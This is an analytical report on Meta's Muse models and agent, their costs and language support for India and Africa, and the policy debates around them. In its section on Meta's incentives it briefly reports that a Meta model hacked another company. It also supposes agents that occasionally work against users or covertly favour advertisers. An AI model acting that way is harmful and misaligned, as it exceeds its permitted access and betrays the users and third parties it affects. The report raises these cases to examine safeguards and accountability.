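Fortune also noted that Meta had not compared the model with OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models. The model ranked below both companies' flagship models on one coding leaderboard. There seem to be no published results for Indian languages, and nothing in Zuckerberg's statement concerned India.

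### How Muse Voice Transcribe works

Meta launched Muse Voice Transcribe at the start of September. It does "streaming" transcription, producing text while a person is still talking. Like live translation, this requires a trade-off between accuracy and speed.

Waiting briefly to hear what follows can help a model identify an unclear word. In Hindi, for example, "kam" means "less" and "kaam" means "work", and the two can sound the same on a bad line. If the next word is "par" ("at"), the speaker almost certainly said "kaam par", "at work". Choosing immediately would sometimes produce the wrong word, but always waiting would delay the easy words too.

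Meta's solution is "adaptive delay", which sets the wait separately for each word according to its difficulty. Suppose nine words in ten need a wait of 0.2 seconds and the tenth needs a full second. A model with a fixed delay long enough for the hard word would always run a second behind. With adaptive delay, the average is

0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.28 seconds

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the method is attractive for live captions or a voice assistant. It is difficult because the model's confidence must be low when it is likely to be wrong. If the model misinterprets a regional pronunciation with high confidence, it won't wait.

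DataNorth's *Meta launches Muse Voice Transcribe* explains that the model can also label more than 20 speakers in a recording and detect when someone has finished speaking, tasks that voice products usually split between separate systems. Speaker labels would be useful for the minutes of a village meeting. Detecting when someone has finished matters on a helpline, because a caller who pauses to find a document doesn't want the machine to start answering.

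Code-switching is probably the most relevant feature for India. According to 9to5Mac, the model follows a speaker who changes language between sentences or within one, so a caller can say "appointment" and "reschedule" in a Hindi sentence without first choosing a language from a menu. Developers can give the model a list of likely words, such as the names of medicines or local villages. Microsoft also mentions mixed Hindi and English in *MAI-Transcribe-2 is the fastest, most accurate and cheapest speech recognition model*, which advertises 60 languages.

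### Which languages, and how well

Meta trained Muse Voice Transcribe on more than 70 languages but had validated only 25 at launch, which presumably means it had checked the quality in those 25 and was satisfied with it. The model may produce usable text in the others, but developers would have to test it to find out.

The five Indian languages with native support are Hindi, Tamil, Telugu, Kannada and Malayalam, according to Punjabi Jagran's *ਬੋਲਦੇ ਹੀ ਟੈਸਟ ’ਚ ਬਦਲ ਜਾਵੇਗੀ ਆਵਾਜ਼* (2026). Punjabi, Bengali and Marathi are not included, although Bengali and Marathi have more speakers in India than any language except Hindi. Four of the five supported languages are the main languages of southern India. Meta may have chosen them because many of the country's technology companies are there, or because it had better recordings for them.

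The five languages include Tamil and Malayalam, in which Omnilingual ASR got roughly half the words wrong in the independent phone-call test, so there was plenty of room for improvement. But Meta does not seem to have published error rates for any of the five. Its main evidence of quality is a first-place ranking on 1 September, reported by IANS, on a streaming leaderboard run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. That ranking alone can't show how well the model understands a Malayalam speaker on a cheap phone.

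### A paid service compared with a download

The Omnilingual models and Muse Voice Transcribe both turn speech into text, but Meta offers them on very different terms.

| | Muse Voice Transcribe | Omnilingual ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | More than 70 in training, 25 validated | More than 1,600 |
| Price | $3 per 1,000 minutes of audio | Free, but users supply the computer |
| Where it runs | Meta's servers | The user's own machine or a rented one |
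| Offline use | No | Yes |
| Fine-tuning by outsiders | No, though they can supply likely words | Yes |

The price is 18 cents per hour of speech. A clinic that recorded 40 ten-minute consultations a day, 25 days a month, would pay $30 a month for 10,000 minutes. At that volume, buying and maintaining a computer to run the free model would probably cost more. A state helpline with a million minutes a month would pay $3,000, and might save money by running its own system if it had the engineers.

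Privacy could matter more than price. DataNorth mentions an option under which Meta keeps none of the customer's data, but the customer still has to send the recording to Meta's servers. A hospital can avoid that by running Omnilingual ASR on its own premises.

Muse Voice Transcribe therefore looks like the better product for a call centre that works in Hindi or Telugu, if it performs well in a trial against Indian systems such as Sarvam's. It has no proven use for speakers of Tulu, Bhojpuri or most African languages, for whom Meta's older free models remain more useful.

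### Muse Wonder

Wang had told the summit that the first models would be good and that later ones would advance the state of the art. On 12 October, Meta released Muse Wonder, the model that fits the second description, along with a stronger version called Muse Wonder Full. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) reports leading results on several tests of memory, coding and agents, programs that carry out tasks instead of only answering questions.

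Meta emphasises two abilities. "Active Memory" means keeping track of facts about a person across conversations and retrieving them when relevant. "Active Focus" means persisting with a hard task, trying another approach when one fails, and checking with the user before an important step. Both would help an assistant that manages someone's affairs for months, which is roughly what Wang described.

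Developers can use Muse Wonder through the Meta Model API and Meta's coding tool, Muse Code, but only Muse Code subscribers can use the Full version. Muse Wonder was also due to reach the Muse agent, starting with paying users, and Meta plans to use it to develop specialised models for everyone else. Meta did not release the weights. The October launch changed little for ordinary people in India, because developer tools would not help them and the Muse agent had not opened there.

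One experiment bears indirectly on smaller languages. Meta compared Muse Wonder Full with an earlier model, Muse Spark 1.3, on tasks it had targeted in the later stages of training and on tasks it had not. Muse Wonder Full did better on the untargeted tasks than its score on the targeted ones would have predicted, which Meta attributes to a larger and stronger base model. If the pattern extends to languages, bigger models might improve in Odia or Hausa without targeted training, but Meta's announcement reports no test of this. The announcement's examples of expert tasks, such as understanding a lease, depend on local law as well as language, and a model can write fluent Hindi while getting an Indian tenancy rule wrong.

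### Muse Spark Open

Three days later Meta released the weights for a large Muse model. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model for coding and long tasks that accepts pictures as well as text. It can process up to a million tokens at once, enough for several long books. An image on the page has "muse-spark-1-2-open-weights" in its file name, which suggests that the model is an open edition of Muse Spark 1.2. If so, it was already a version behind Muse Spark 1.3.

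The model has 816 billion parameters but uses 42 billion, or about 5%, for each token (a small piece of text). Models of this type contain many sub-networks, and a small component selects a few of them for each token. This reduces computation but doesn't save much memory, because the next token may use different sub-networks, so the computer has to keep them all loaded.

A computer stores each parameter as a number with a certain count of bits, and there are eight bits in a byte. The memory for the weights is therefore

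memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter / 8

At 8 bits each, 816 billion parameters take up 816 gigabytes. Rounding each parameter to 4 bits reduces that to 408 gigabytes, usually with some loss of accuracy. The loss could be worse in languages the model handles less well, so an Indian user should test the 4-bit version separately.

| Bits per parameter | Memory for weights | Gaming cards (24 GB each) | Data-centre cards (80 GB each) |
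|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,632 GB | 68 | 21 |
| 8 | 816 GB | 34 | 11 |
| 4 | 408 GB | 17 | 6 |

These card counts are minimums, since a working system also needs memory for the text it is processing. The team on OncoSeg, the tumour-outlining project, rented four gaming cards with 96 gigabytes of memory in total, less than a quarter of what Muse Spark Open needs even at 4 bits.

Meta promotes a different arrangement, two Apple Mac Studio desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. Together they have 1,024 gigabytes, which leaves about 200 for everything else at 8 bits. The speed depends on how quickly each computer can read its memory, which Meta gives as 1.2 terabytes per second. At 8 bits, one token requires reading about 42 gigabytes of weights, so if the two machines take turns, the upper limit is

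1,200 / 42 ≈ 29 tokens per second

A model that used all 816 billion parameters for every token would generate about 1.5 tokens per second. Twenty-nine tokens per second is fast enough for one researcher reading the output, but too slow for a class of 60 students or an app with thousands of customers.

Fine-tuning is even harder, because conventional training often needs around 16 bytes per parameter to store corrections and running averages along with the weights. For this model, that comes to about 13 terabytes. Low-rank adaptation, which the OncoSeg team used, avoids most of the extra memory but still requires the original weights to be loaded. A well-funded Indian institute could rent enough machines for a short project, but a small university department would get further with a model a hundredth of the size.

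Developers who can't run Muse Spark Open can pay a hosting company to run it for them, and Meta lists several, including Together AI, Groq and Fireworks AI. This is probably the realistic choice for an Indian start-up. It wouldn't have to buy hardware and could switch hosts if one raised its prices, but it would have to send its customers' data to the host.

Muse Spark Open also differs from the Omnilingual models in its licence. Companies of any size can use the Omnilingual models commercially under Apache 2.0, but Muse Spark Open comes under Meta's own Muse Model License. Meta describes that licence's commercial terms as "limited" and says that many developers won't have to pay, but it didn't specify in the announcement who has to pay or ask permission. A start-up would be wise to have a lawyer read the licence before building a business on the model, especially if it hopes to become large.

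In the announcement's title, Meta claims only to have the most capable American open-weight model, and a developer in Bengaluru can download a Chinese one just as easily. The announcement doesn't list supported languages, so anyone choosing between the two for work in Marathi would have to run their own comparison.

### Muse Ember

Muse Ember, Meta's smallest Muse model, may matter more to Indian developers than the larger ones because it is so cheap. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) lists it at 10 cents per million input tokens and 50 cents per million output tokens. Meta designed the model for tasks that software repeats all day, such as extracting facts from documents or routing messages to the right department.

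Suppose a start-up wants to extract names and plot numbers from 10,000 land records. If each record has 5,000 tokens and the model writes 500, the job uses 50 million input tokens and 5 million output tokens. The input costs $5.00 and the output $2.50, for a total of $7.50. Records in an Indian script might cost more, since they tend to use more tokens.

Muse Ember scored 36 on a general index from Artificial Analysis, the same as Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, and well above OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, which scored 28. It cost about a third as much per task as Haiku. It did worse than Haiku on one test of engineering work. On a test of professional work with long documents, it tied with Luna for first place, but its score was only 22.8, so the start-up should still have someone check the plot numbers.

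None of the ten tests in Meta's table is specifically multilingual. One is an internal "Personal Superintelligence Index", which combines personal and office tasks. Muse Ember scored 46.8 on it, against 36.1 for Haiku and 37.0 for Luna. Meta has evidently turned Wang's phrase into something it can measure, but only Meta can calculate the score, so it is weak evidence for anyone else. Muse Ember is available through the Meta Model API, without downloadable weights.

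### The Muse agent

Meta launched the Muse agent, a consumer product that runs on these models, in the United States on 8 September. Reuters' *Meta Launches Muse, Agent That Can Access Other Apps To Send Emails* (2026) called it the centrepiece of Zuckerberg's plan to bring personal superintelligence to the billions of people who use Meta's services.

A user gives the agent a goal, such as finding a cheap flight or sending an email. The agent makes a plan and, once the user has authorised it, carries out the plan through websites and connected apps. *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (Schenck, 2026) reported that the agent initially ran on Muse Spark and that it runs inside a private virtual machine, a walled-off computer in a data centre. A second agent, Sentinel, checks that the first does nothing online that the user hasn't approved. Hindustan Times' *‘Works 24/7 to get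 things done’* (2026) reported that people could use the agent in its own app or directly in WhatsApp.

This is close to the assistant in Wang's speech, which would contact venues and arrange invitations. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reported that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts in a month and a half, though that figure doesn't measure how many use the agent regularly.

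The title of Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes the agent as "Built for Everyone", but the first countries to get it were rich and outside the Global South. Canada followed on 18 September, and Japan and Singapore had it by 10 November. Manga (2026), in *Could Meta Muse change How You Use AI?*, reported on 24 November that the agent had launched in the United Kingdom. Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) announced its arrival in the European Union on 7 December, with examples such as a ski weekend in the French Alps.

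Kapoor (2026), in *Meta Muse not available in India*, reported on 8 October that some Indians could see the icon for Meta's agent, Muse, when they went to share a reel or post on Instagram. If they selected it and tapped "Get app", they saw a message saying the app was "not available in your country".

In the latest firm news, Free Press Journal's *Meta Muse India Pricing Tipped* reported on 10 November that Indian users were on a waitlist and that Meta had not confirmed a launch date. There seems to have been no Indian launch since. Some people reportedly got access by using a VPN, which makes a phone appear to be in another country, and kept that access after turning the VPN off. They risk losing their linked Meta accounts because Meta's terms require users to be physically in a supported country.

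The same article cited a report in The Hindu that rupee prices had appeared, at 1,799 a month for the Power plan and 8,999 for Max. Meta has not confirmed them. The American prices are $20 and $100, and by the article's conversion, the Indian prices would be only about 5% lower. If the figures are right, Meta plans to charge Indians almost the same as Americans, who earn far more on average. But the agent is also free within limits, and most Indians would probably use only the free version.

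Meta hasn't explained the delay. Adapting an agent to India takes more than translation. To book a train from Chennai to Madurai, the agent would have to understand the request in Tamil, use the Indian railways' booking site, handle a one-time password and pay through UPI. An agent also does far more computation than a chatbot, so it is expensive to offer for free in countries where advertising brings in little. Either problem could explain why the launch began in richer countries.

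Meta has said Muse will come to its Ray-Ban glasses in India "in the coming months". Free Press Journal mentioned reports that Muse may soon replace Meta AI in WhatsApp. If that happens in India, people there would be able to use the agent in an app they already use every day, without downloading anything.

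## The dispute over whose needs Meta's AI serves

India's telecoms regulator stopped an earlier free Meta service, Free Basics. That dispute, in 2015 and 2016, was about who benefits when an American company gives poor people a service it controls, and Wang's speech raised much the same question a decade later. He argued that competition would force Meta to act responsibly. The argument is fairly convincing for mistakes that users can see, but much less so for hidden mistakes or harm to people who aren't users. India already regulates AI about as lightly as Wang wanted, and its main data-protection duties don't take effect until May 2027. Open-weight models make India less dependent on Meta, but Meta still decides which models to release next.

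### Free Basics

In 2013 Facebook, as Meta was then called, founded Internet.org with six other companies to make internet access cheaper in poorer countries. Its app let customers of partner phone companies use selected websites, including Facebook, without data charges, but they still had to pay for data to use the rest of the internet. In September 2015, as criticism grew in India, Facebook renamed the app Free Basics, according to the Jackson School of International Studies.

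Net neutrality is the principle that phone companies should treat all internet traffic alike. Zuckerberg (2015), in *Free Basics protects net neutrality*, compared the Free Basics app to a library, which does a lot of good without having every book, and a public hospital, which saves lives without offering every treatment. Global Voices' *Millions of Indians Slam Facebook's ‘Free Basics’ App* (2015) quoted him as saying the app "isn't about Facebook's commercial interests".

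Nikhil Pahwa, a co-founder of the Save the Internet coalition, replied that Facebook was rejecting the option of giving the poor free access to the open internet (Fortune, 2015). In an article republished by the Centre for Internet & Society, he called the scheme "a land grab", and the founder of Paytm, an Indian payments company, objected that businesses could no longer compete on equal terms if some could buy preferential treatment from phone companies. The library comparison was weak for a similar reason, since a public library isn't owned by an author whose books it lends.

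The Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) banned such schemes on 8 February 2016. TRAI's *Prohibition of Discriminatory Tariffs for Data Services Regulations, 2016* (2016) forbids phone companies from charging different prices for data depending on what the customer looks at. The penalty is 50,000 rupees a day, up to 5 million. Phone companies may still give away data that works on the whole internet and cut prices in an emergency.

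TRAI acknowledged that free access to a few sites might bring people online. But most Indians had no internet access yet, and TRAI worried that a company's choice of sites would shape what new users knew of the world. It also doubted supporters' prediction that people who couldn't afford data would later move to the paid internet. TRAI preferred a general ban to judging each scheme separately, partly because long investigations favour companies that can pay for lawyers.

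Some critics had called Free Basics neo-colonial. Marc Andreessen, then a Facebook board member, responded with a tweet about India and colonialism, and Zuckerberg publicly rebuked him. Meyer (2016), in *Here’s How Facebook Can Avoid Playing the Part of the Colonialist*, called the tweet deeply offensive but thought it drew attention to a real problem with Free Basics.

The ban concerns the price of data, so it doesn't prevent Meta from offering a free AI agent in India, but a phone company couldn't make data free for that agent alone. A free agent is also less restrictive than Free Basics was, because anyone with a data plan can open a rival's app instead. TRAI's worry about first-time users still seems relevant, because someone whose only experience of AI is Meta's assistant in WhatsApp may not know what else is available.

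### Wang's argument from incentives

Wang expected his audience to doubt that Meta would develop AI responsibly, and asked them to "take us at our incentives", according to Digital Watch's transcript. His argument has four premises:

1. A personal AI will know its user so intimately that people will use it only if they trust it.
2. If it doesn't work as well or as safely as Meta promises, people will stop using it.
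3. Competitors are ready to take those customers.
4. Losing customers and public trust would hurt Meta.

He concluded that Meta has a strong commercial reason to be responsible. Zuckerberg took the argument further in *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay Meta published on 10 August 2026. He wrote that if billions of people use and scrutinise personal agents, Meta will have solved the problem of aligning AI with individuals' interests. But when people use a product, that shows only that they find it acceptable compared with the alternatives they know about. Billions of people could rely on an agent that usually helps them but occasionally works against them.

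Some failures are easy to notice. If an agent books a wedding hall for the wrong day, the user will find out and may well switch to another agent. Rarer failures are harder to judge from experience. Suppose one agent makes a serious mistake in 1% of tasks and another in 2%. The chances of getting through 100 tasks without a mistake are

0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 37% and 0.98<sup>100</sup> ≈ 13%

Many people would therefore see no mistakes from either agent, and couldn't tell that one was twice as bad as the other. This also assumes they recognise every mistake. Someone who follows slightly poor advice about diabetes may never connect it with their health a year later.

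In discussing Free Basics, TRAI called internet access an "experience good", which people understand only after using it, and doubted that disclosure would help those who couldn't interpret the information. People often can't judge medical or financial advice even after using it. Reviewers and researchers can pool many users' experiences, but they test far more in English than in Odia, so users of smaller languages have less evidence to rely on.

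### Leaving the agent and leaving WhatsApp

WhatsApp is hard to leave, even for a better messaging app, because anyone who switches loses touch with the people who stay, unless they use both. Although a whole family might prefer another app, each member has a reason to wait for the others to switch.

Wang could fairly reply that people can stop using Meta's agent without leaving WhatsApp, by opening a competitor's assistant in another app. But this also weakens the threat to Meta, which would keep them as WhatsApp users. Meta's agent is more convenient too, because Meta excludes rival general-purpose assistants from WhatsApp in India.

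The agent's memory is another obstacle. After a year, it may have stored a user's medicines, relatives' birthdays and preferred train seats, and a new agent would have to collect all of these details again. Wang's argument would be much stronger if users could easily export these memories in a form that competitors can read.

### Advertising and people who aren't customers

Meta earns most of its money from advertisers, whose interests may differ from those of users. PPC Land, an online marketing site, reported that Zuckerberg's essay never uses the word "advertising", and contrasted this with Meta's quarterly advertising revenue of $59.36 billion. An agent that knows a woman is planning a wedding could help her find a cheap venue, or it could help a venue advertise to her. She might not notice if it ranked an advertiser slightly higher than it should.

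Wang addressed the worry that Meta wants people hooked on their screens. He said personal superintelligence is meant to do the opposite, by helping people pursue their goals and deepen their relationships. Subscriptions could support this aim, because Meta would still earn money from subscribers if the agent reduced their time online. But most Indians would probably use the free version, so Meta would be more likely to earn money there from advertising.

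Zuckerberg also promised a private mode in which even Meta can't see what people tell their agents. If Meta builds the mode as described, the company couldn't use those conversations to choose advertisements. PPC Land noted that the promise covers agents but not Meta's other platforms. How many people the mode protects would also depend on whether it is on by default and whether free users get it.

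The incentives argument is weakest for people who aren't customers. Someone who uses an agent to write convincing scam messages may be satisfied with it, and the victims can't put pressure on the company by cancelling a subscription. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports that one of Meta's models hacked another company days before the essay appeared. Meta can lose public trust over such an incident, which gives it a reason to be careful, but the pressure comes more from reporters and regulators than from dissatisfied customers.

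### Meta's safeguards

Besides arguing from incentives, Wang said Meta publishes evaluation data and model cards, which describe a model's intended use and performance. Before a release, Meta assesses risks, has testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, and fine-tunes the model to reduce the problems they find. After the release, it monitors overall patterns in how people use its AI, which could reveal some of the rare failures that individual users miss.

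Meta has followed through on at least part of this. On 8 April 2026, the day it released Muse Spark, Meta published *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), which announced a stricter version of its safety framework. Meta's full safety report for the model, *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026), is dated 28 April, so people used the model for almost three weeks before outsiders could read it. The report concluded that safeguards had reduced catastrophic risks to an acceptable level.

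Meta dated its report on the next version the same day as the release. According to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), the model reached the "high risk" threshold in some areas before Meta added safeguards, though not for loss of control. Meta judged the remaining risk to be moderate or lower in every area. Meta deserves credit for publishing this, which gives outsiders specific claims to question. But a Tamil speaker can't learn from a finding about catastrophic risk whether the agent gives sound advice or keeps private information private.

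In the August essay, Zuckerberg added that Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for new models and review whether each release meets them. He wrote that no one, including him, should make such decisions alone. Board review is a better safeguard than customer choice against dangers that customers can't see. But Meta is a founder-controlled company, as he acknowledged, so the directors may struggle to overrule him.

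### What Wang asked governments to do

Wang asked governments to help secure talent, energy, data and compute (processing power). He also wanted "bold national AI strategies" and policies that encourage innovation, without "patchworks of inconsistent regulations".

More electricity and computing power would help Indian start-ups and also help Meta serve half a billion daily users. Data is the most contentious of the programme's four parts, because Wang didn't say whose data he meant or who should control it. Republic World's *From Talent To Data* reported his request alongside a warning from Mukesh Ambani, chairman of Reliance Industries, about a future in which "compute is concentrated, data is controlled" and inequality grows.

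India had already accepted much of what Wang wanted. The government's AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 recommend using existing laws for now instead of passing a general AI law, and one of their principles is "innovation over restraint". India Briefing's *How Do India's IT Act and DPDP Act Apply to Businesses* (2026) identifies two main laws for companies using AI, both national: the Information Technology Act of 2000 and the Digital Personal Data Protection (DPDP) Act of 2023. Some industries have further rules, such as the central bank's requirement to keep payment data in India, but bank records arguably need more protection than information such as holiday plans.

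Inconsistent rules are a bigger problem across Africa, where a company may have to deal with more than 50 governments. Raymond Ononiwu, who runs the African infrastructure company Horus Labs, made this point in the podcast *An African Perspective for Building AI for Global South* (Singh and Ononiwu, 2026). He also complained that some African countries regulate AI before they have a single cluster of AI chips. But a country without data centres can still need rules, because its citizens can use foreign chatbots on their phones. Ononiwu also builds data centres, so he has his own reasons for wanting fewer rules.

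### Data protection and an AI that remembers

The DPDP Act is the Indian law most relevant to a personal AI. Under its consent rules, a company must say which personal data it wants and why, and may use the data only as needed for that purpose. People can ask to see, correct or erase their data, and withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. Companies must protect the data and report breaches. For anyone under 18, the Act generally requires a parent's consent and prohibits behavioural tracking and targeted advertising.

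Suppose a man tells Meta's agent that he has diabetes so it can plan his meals. If he consented only to meal planning, Meta couldn't use the diagnosis to choose his advertisements. If he withdrew his consent, Meta would have to delete the diagnosis from the agent's memory, unless another law required keeping it. If Meta had also trained a model on the conversation, removing the conversation's influence would be much harder than deleting a stored note, because training spreads each example's effect across many weights.

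Another difficulty is that users share information about other people. The same man might mention his sister's depression when asking how to support her. She may not know that the agent remembers it, and a consent screen designed for the user doesn't obtain her consent.

These protections aren't yet fully in force. The main rules take full effect on 13 May 2027, according to Sharma's *The $1 trillion digital ambition hits its regulatory clock*. The government has clarified some of them in an order on audits and on consent for children and people with disabilities (India Briefing, *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India*, 2026). The order could affect disabled people who rely on an AI assistant.

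Another part of the system began on 13 November 2026, when companies could first apply to become "consent managers", intermediaries that will let people manage their consent to different companies' use of their data. Prokerala's *Personal data protection* (2026) reported that applicants must be Indian companies with a net worth of at least 20 million rupees. Verma (2026), in *DPDP Dilemma*, questioned whether the Data Protection Board, which has to approve applicants, was ready. If Meta opens its agent to Indians before May, they will be able to give it intimate details before the Act fully protects them.

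### Zuckerberg's essay and American leadership

The August essay addressed the whole world, but parts of it read differently in India than in America. Zuckerberg argued that concentrated power is the main danger of superintelligence, and that the remedy is to distribute AI widely so that people and institutions can keep each other in check. As an example, he imagined a world where one person has a superintelligent lawyer, and therefore an unfair advantage in court, and then a world where everyone has one.

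PPC Land pointed out that he skipped the case in between, where everybody has access but some have much more than others. That case matters most for the Global South. Zuckerberg promised free versions for billions of people and an auction for those who want to buy more computing power. He said the auction would give everyone the lowest possible price and direct capacity to what people find most valuable. But an auction measures value by what people can pay, so a bank in New York could outbid a clinic in Bihar even if the clinic's request would do more good.

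Zuckerberg also wanted American AI to lead, with systems that "encode our values" distributed around the world. By "our values" he meant individual empowerment and democratic principles, which many Indians share. Still, this goal is in some tension with Wang's statement in New Delhi that countries should build "for your needs, not ours". In the essay, he also supported continued American export controls on AI chips to slow foreign labs. Zuckerberg's main target appears to be China, but Ononiwu named export controls as one reason African companies can't always get the chips they want.

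Other positions Zuckerberg took in the essay would help Indian developers. He opposed restrictions on foreign open models and defended distillation, in which developers train one model on another's output. An Indian company could use distillation to make a small, cheap model for Marathi. He also wrote that Meta would resume releasing "some open source models soon".

ThePrint read the essay partly as a statement of Meta's goals for AI and partly as an argument for releasing models openly. Sridharan (2026), in *What Silicon Valley's Open-Weight AI Push Means for India*, thought open release served Meta's interests, because Meta gains when closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic lose ground. Open models could still benefit India, but Meta may stop releasing them if doing so no longer serves its interests.

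### Building on Meta's models or training Indian ones

The case for open weights is that developers save the cost of training a model and keep control of their copy. According to the Linux Foundation study that Meta commissioned, 76% of Indian start-ups have built their products with open-source AI. The figure isn't specific to Meta's models, but it suggests that many Indian start-ups already depend on AI that others have released.

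The case against relying on Meta's downloadable models is that Meta writes the licence and decides whether to release a successor. It kept the first Muse Spark closed in April, then opened a later version in October under a licence with limited commercial terms. Without a successor, a downloaded copy will gradually fall behind newer models.

Closed models carry a more immediate risk, which is that users abroad can lose access to them. Sridharan writes that Anthropic had to switch off two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for users outside America. He concludes from this that India must have its own models.

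The table compares an Indian developer's position under three arrangements.

| Question | Meta's paid service | Downloaded Meta model | Model trained in India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can Meta cut off access? | Yes | Not to a copy already downloaded | No |
| Where does customers' data go? | To Meta's servers | To a computer the developer chooses | Depends on the host |
| Who decides on the next version? | Meta | Meta | The Indian maker |
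| Who needs to obtain the chips? | Meta | The developer or a hosting company | The maker and the host |

Sarvam AI makes India's best-known sovereign models, which are built and controlled within the country. At an event before the summit, a diplomat from the Indian embassy in Washington said that Sarvam was training models from scratch in 22 Indian languages and six United Nations languages, to handle both voice and text (Stimson Center, *Democratizing AI*, 2026). Voice would let a farmer speak to a device instead of typing.

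Sarvam launched new models at the New Delhi summit, and OpenUK described the launch as proprietary, so a sovereign model isn't necessarily open. A start-up in India that builds on a closed domestic model still depends on another company's prices and decisions, though Indian courts and regulators have more influence over that company than over Meta.

Sarvam is already competitive on price. Sridharan gives about 4 rupees per million input tokens and 16 per million output tokens for its 105-billion-parameter model. At those prices, the 10,000 land records that would cost $7.50 to process with Muse Ember (50 million input tokens and 5 million output tokens) would cost

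50 × 4 + 5 × 16 = 280 rupees

or about $3.10 at 90 rupees to the dollar, if both models divided the text into the same number of tokens. The comparison doesn't show which would make fewer mistakes.

Sridharan recommends combining the two approaches. In his example, a bank runs an American open-weight model in its own Indian data centre for anything involving customers' accounts. It uses Sarvam for routine questions in Hindi or Tamil, and sends only the hardest work to a closed frontier model, so no supplier becomes indispensable. This seems sensible for a large bank, though maintaining three systems would be a lot of work for a small company. Sridharan also warns that easily downloaded models could make India complacent about building its own.

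A model trained in India can still have foreign dependencies. Anand Raghuraman of Mastercard said at the Stimson Center event that decisions in Washington would partly determine how much computing power India can get. Another panellist, the researcher Jibu Elias, thought the main constraint was infrastructure, such as reliable power and land. Reliance has announced a 10-trillion-rupee (about $110 billion) plan that includes sovereign computing infrastructure, according to Financial Express. Few other countries in the Global South have a company that could attempt anything similar.

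### Power, cables and capital in Africa

Ononiwu thinks most African countries shouldn't try to train frontier models. He compares training a model to inventing an engine, and inference (running the finished model) to operating a transport system every day. A country can buy the engine elsewhere, but it needs its own roads and airports. In AI, that means reliable power, internet connections, computers to run models, and some capacity to fine-tune small ones.

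Data centres need reliable network connections as well as cheap electricity. Ononiwu puts the price of electricity at about 3 US cents per kilowatt-hour in Ethiopia, 8 to 9 in Virginia, a global hub for data centres, and 15 in Rwanda, where his company is building. But Ethiopia has only one carrier for overland fibre-optic cable, so a data centre there has no alternative if that network fails.

His figures also show why capital matters more than the price of power. He says a single rack of advanced Nvidia chips costs about $4 million. If it draws 120 kilowatts all year, its electricity at Rwanda's price costs

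120 × 8,760 hours × $0.15 ≈ $158,000

excluding cooling. That is about 4% of the purchase price. At Ethiopia's price, the bill would be about $32,000. The saving is welcome, but a company that borrows $4 million at a high interest rate could easily pay more than that in extra interest. Power cuts are expensive for the same reason, because the owner is still paying for chips that aren't running.

Open weights help countries obtain a model, which Ononiwu considers the least urgent part of the problem for most of them. They help less with power, cables and loans. He describes sovereignty as a spectrum and advises each government to decide which parts of the system it needs to control. A health ministry might keep patients' records and its own fine-tuned model on computers inside the country, while using foreign chips and a base model from Meta or a Chinese company. It could replace the base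 model later if it had kept the records and transcripts needed to fine-tune another one.
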